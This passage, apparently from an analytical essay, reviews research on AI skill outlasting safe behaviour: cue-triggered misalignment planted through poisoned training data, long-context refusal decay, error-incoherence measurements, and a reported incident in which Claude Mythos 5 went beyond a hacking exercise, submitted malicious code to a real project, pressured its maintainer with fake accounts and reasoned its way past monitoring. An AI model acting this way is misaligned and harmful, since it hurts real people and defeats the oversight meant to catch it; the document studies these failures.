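The instruction is harmless in itself, but it resembles the coding examples. When the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations, the models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts contained cues related to code.

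The models' skills seemed to survive. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but gave some when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea. On a multiple-choice truthfulness test without such cues, it scored as well as before the training.

These switches are weaker than the collapses on sums, because most answers stayed harmless even with the cue. But on some questions, misaligned answers appeared abruptly once the share of insecure code passed a threshold.

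In both papers, the researchers put the bad examples into the training data themselves, so the experiments show that a network can learn such switches, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce them. Dubiński and colleagues argue that real training data may contain bad examples by accident, diluted by good ones in much the same way as in their experiments. A developer who didn't know about those examples wouldn't know which cues to test.

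Skill and safe behavior can also separate without a switch. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* that a model could keep most of its skill at ordinary tasks but comply with harmful requests much more often when the form of its inputs changed.

### When skill and refusals fall together

The agents that Hadeliya and colleagues tested in long contexts lost skill and safe behavior in different combinations. Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the context grew, but its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks also dropped severely between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and it could do essentially nothing at 200,000. Someone who looked only at its refusals would have thought it was becoming more dangerous.

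GPT-4.1-nano lost skill but refused more. At 200,000 tokens, its score on harmless tasks had fallen from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful ones had fallen to about a third of its starting level. The extra refusals may have had little to do with safety training, so this may not be a case of values holding while skill fails, though it resembles one.

DeepSeek-V3.1 came slightly closer to the worrying combination, in which competence survives but value behaviour fails. It lost only about ten percentage points on harmless tasks. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its score on harmful tasks rose, possibly because it refused slightly less often.

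A system can also become more dangerous before it becomes useless. Suppose an agent refuses 95% of harmful tasks inside the tested range and completes 95% of those it accepts, so it completes about 5% of all harmful tasks. Somewhat past the range, it refuses only 50% and completes 80% of the rest, which is 40% of the total. Much further out, it refuses only 5% but completes just 2% of the rest, or about 2% of the total. A developer who tested only inside the range and much further out would miss the rise to 40% in between.

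Hadeliya and colleagues report that Grok 4 Fast's score on harmful tasks stayed near its starting level until its skill collapsed. Its refusals had started to fall long before then, so such a peak was possible.

### Failures without a consistent aim

A system whose skill fails might also stay active but stop pursuing any consistent aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of this kind. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

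error = bias² + variance

The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A bookkeeping system that gives the same wrong total every time has an error-incoherence of 0, because all of its error is bias. If its answers instead scatter around the right total, all of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder questions need more reasoning, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

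Increasing model size did not solve the problem. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more consistent as models grew, but errors on the hardest questions stayed as incoherent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. In small transformers trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface, bias shrank faster than variance as the models grew. They seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to move steadily toward it.

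Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, there is less reason to worry that skill will survive when values fail, because hiding an error for months requires consistent effort.

However, error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose a system's error is 0.10 on short tasks, with 40% from variance, and 0.30 on long tasks, with 70% from variance. The consistent part falls from 60% to 30% of the error, but its absolute size rises from 0.06 to 0.09. Longer tasks could therefore increase both accidents and consistent misbehavior.

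The tasks also had clear targets, and the researchers believe the models' training objectives matched those targets reasonably well. They warn that bias from a wrong objective could dominate as models improve. Training a system to be honest carries this risk when graders can't check its reports.

Averaging several answers, like voting between models, removes only the errors that the answers don't share. When the researchers averaged the probabilities from several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. A company could repeat a calculation and average the results, but it can't use averaging to correct a payment that its system has already sent.

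### An attack the model called harmful

In July 2026, AISI tested a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

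In the worst run, the AI submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have misunderstood the situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the moment before the attack in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its earlier record with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the situation.

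With about four edits giving evidence of harm, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with 16 such edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

This is a fairly clear case of skill surviving while value behavior fails. It is also a problem for the hopeful argument, because the model could judge the attack correctly but didn't act on that judgment. The researchers suggest that alignment training may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't test this without details of the training. They also varied the evidence rather than the length of the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether good behavior decayed gradually or collapsed.

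The model did make reasoning errors, but every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human developer who uses Claude would have the same file. Random errors should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning".

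Chance may still have affected which runs went wrong, since Mythos 5 stayed within the exercise in 34 of the 43 original runs. The simulations all started when it was about to submit the malicious code, so they measure how firmly it held to the plan but not how often it would form one.

Five other models, three Claude models and two from OpenAI, also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Claude models, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

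Newer models have not improved consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in this experiment, but it reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which generally leads models not to attack. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

Motivated reasoning can also make misconduct harder to catch. After an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made it look justified. A bookkeeping system that reasoned this way might decide that a missing million dollars was part of a test, omit it from the report, and record an explanation that an auditor would accept.
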